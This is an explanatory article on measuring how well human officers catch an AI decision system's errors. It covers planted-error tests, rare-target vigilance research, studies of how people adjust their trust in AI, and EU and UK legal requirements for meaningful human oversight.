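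### Errors that almost never happen

Suppose the AI improves until it makes one error in 1,000 recommendations. An officer who catches half of its errors still misses one in every 2,000 recommendations. If she reviews 50 recommendations a day, her reviews will include one error every four weeks on average, with a 37% chance of none in any given four weeks.

Her rejections will also nearly always be wrong. If she rejects 2% of correct recommendations, then in every 1,000 recommendations she will reject about 20 correct ones and catch half an error on average, which is 40 false alarms for each error caught. If colleagues tell her 40 times in a row that her objection was mistaken, she has good reason to stop objecting.

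Experiments on visual search show that people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in the threshold, the c of signal detection theory. People who rarely find a target want stronger evidence before they report one. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped them keep finding rare ones.

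The effect also appears among experts doing real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

The effect may be smaller for a clerk reading applications than for a radiologist searching images, but it could still distort the test. An office that gives officers a batch with an error in every second case will probably overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work. Planting one error in every 200 recommendations would be closer to real conditions, though still several times the natural rate. At 50 recommendations a day, one officer would need 120 working days to see 30 planted errors, and a team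 of ten would see 30 between them in 12 days.

Without planted errors, rare mistakes take even longer to measure. An office would have to process about 30,000 recommendations to see thirty natural errors. If an auditor checks n approved recommendations and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 takes 6,000 checks with no errors found. An office whose AI is this accurate may do better to look for patterns across many cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. For example, an analyst might notice that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since the last update, which no officer would see from her own cases alone.

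### How people react to an AI's successes and failures

How carefully a reviewer checks an AI's work depends partly on how often she expects it to be wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how this expectation changes. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI for three tasks of ten cases each. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar-checking cases, 60% of the travel-planning cases and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

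The researchers compared these estimates with the change that probability theory recommends:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100% if the AI was right and 0% if it was wrong. The number of cases seen so far is t, and n₀ is the number of cases the person's initial opinion counts as. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had already seen nine cases. One failure should lower her estimate by 80 ÷ 10 = 8 percentage points. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but by only about half as much as they should have, which in this example would be about 4 points.

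Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points in their estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next, although its accuracy on one task was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. These estimates strongly predicted whether they let the AI answer. An office that uses one AI for both letters and eligibility decisions should therefore test review of each separately, since good letters may make officers trust its decisions too much.

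Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people responded only weakly to errors. They showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. If the error rate stayed the same, that chance would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst tools, while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have bid cautiously for reasons other than the errors they saw.

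The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was small and not significant (23 cents compared with 25). An employer can't assume that one glaring mistake will make staff wary.

Both experiments probably make learning look easier than it is at work, because participants found out whether the AI had been right. An officer who never hears about an error may count it as one of the AI's successes. The formula also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same. After 1,000 cases, a single failure should move the officer's belief by only about a tenth of a point, so even someone who followed the formula perfectly would be slow to notice that an update had made the AI worse. The physicians who worked with a failing AI had the same problem after far fewer cases. It is safer to tell reviewers when the AI changes and to plant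 new errors soon afterwards.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the law itself uses.

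For remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone in a crowd by their face, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026.

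Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because an officer could explain the term and still approve every planted error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Organisations that use the systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but it requires that oversight can be effective, and a planted-error test is one of the few ways to produce evidence of that.

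The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can't avoid this restriction by having a person merely click "approve", because the official EU guidelines, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes them, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

UK law now uses similar words, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets out what the reviewer should do and have:

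- She reviews the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence it.
- She has the discretion and authority to change it.
- She has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks.
- She considers the relevant data.

The guidance applies these criteria to every decision about a person, so reviewing only a sample is not enough. Planting errors in a sample is still a good way to test the review, as long as someone reviews every case.

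The same hiring process can pass this test for one applicant and fail it for another. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on employers' use of recruitment tools, a manager reads the applications that the software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated. The employer could reveal this problem by planting strong applications marked red. Planting weak applications marked green would test only the manager's review of applications that already get read.

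Passing the legal test doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. An officer could study every application, have full authority to change the outcome and still miss half of the AI's errors. Her involvement might well count as meaningful under the test, but the office would still need to improve its review.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power means the reviewer can change what the system does or the consequences. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. Self-control means she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent this. Fitting intentions means she wants to reduce the risk. The table compares each condition with the law and with results that would suggest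 the condition is missing.

| Condition | Closest legal requirement | Warning sign in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to override or stop the system | She rejects a planted error, but the decision goes ahead |
| Epistemic access | Training, and understanding of the system's limits | She misses errors that a colleague with the full file catches |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | She catches fewer errors late in a shift |
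| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent in Article 14 or the UK criteria | She catches overpayments but lets wrongful refusals through |

The legal texts offer the least help with the last condition. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who also has to make sure the AI treats applicants fairly. If fairness means interviewing people who look less suitable, her two jobs conflict, and neither training nor an override button will resolve that. Accountability can also work against good intentions. If a reviewer has to write a report only when she overrides the AI, she has a reason to agree with it.

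The conditions are deliberately vague, since how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the job. This makes them hard to disprove. If a well-trained, motivated officer misses an error, one can always say that she lacked sufficient access to the facts. The conditions are more useful for working out why a review failed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

A planted-error test has the opposite weakness, since a catch rate of 50% doesn't show why officers missed the rest. The office can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. If officers catch many more errors when they have twice as long for each application, the caseload is probably too heavy. If the extra time doesn't help, the office could try giving them the original payslips instead of the AI's summary.
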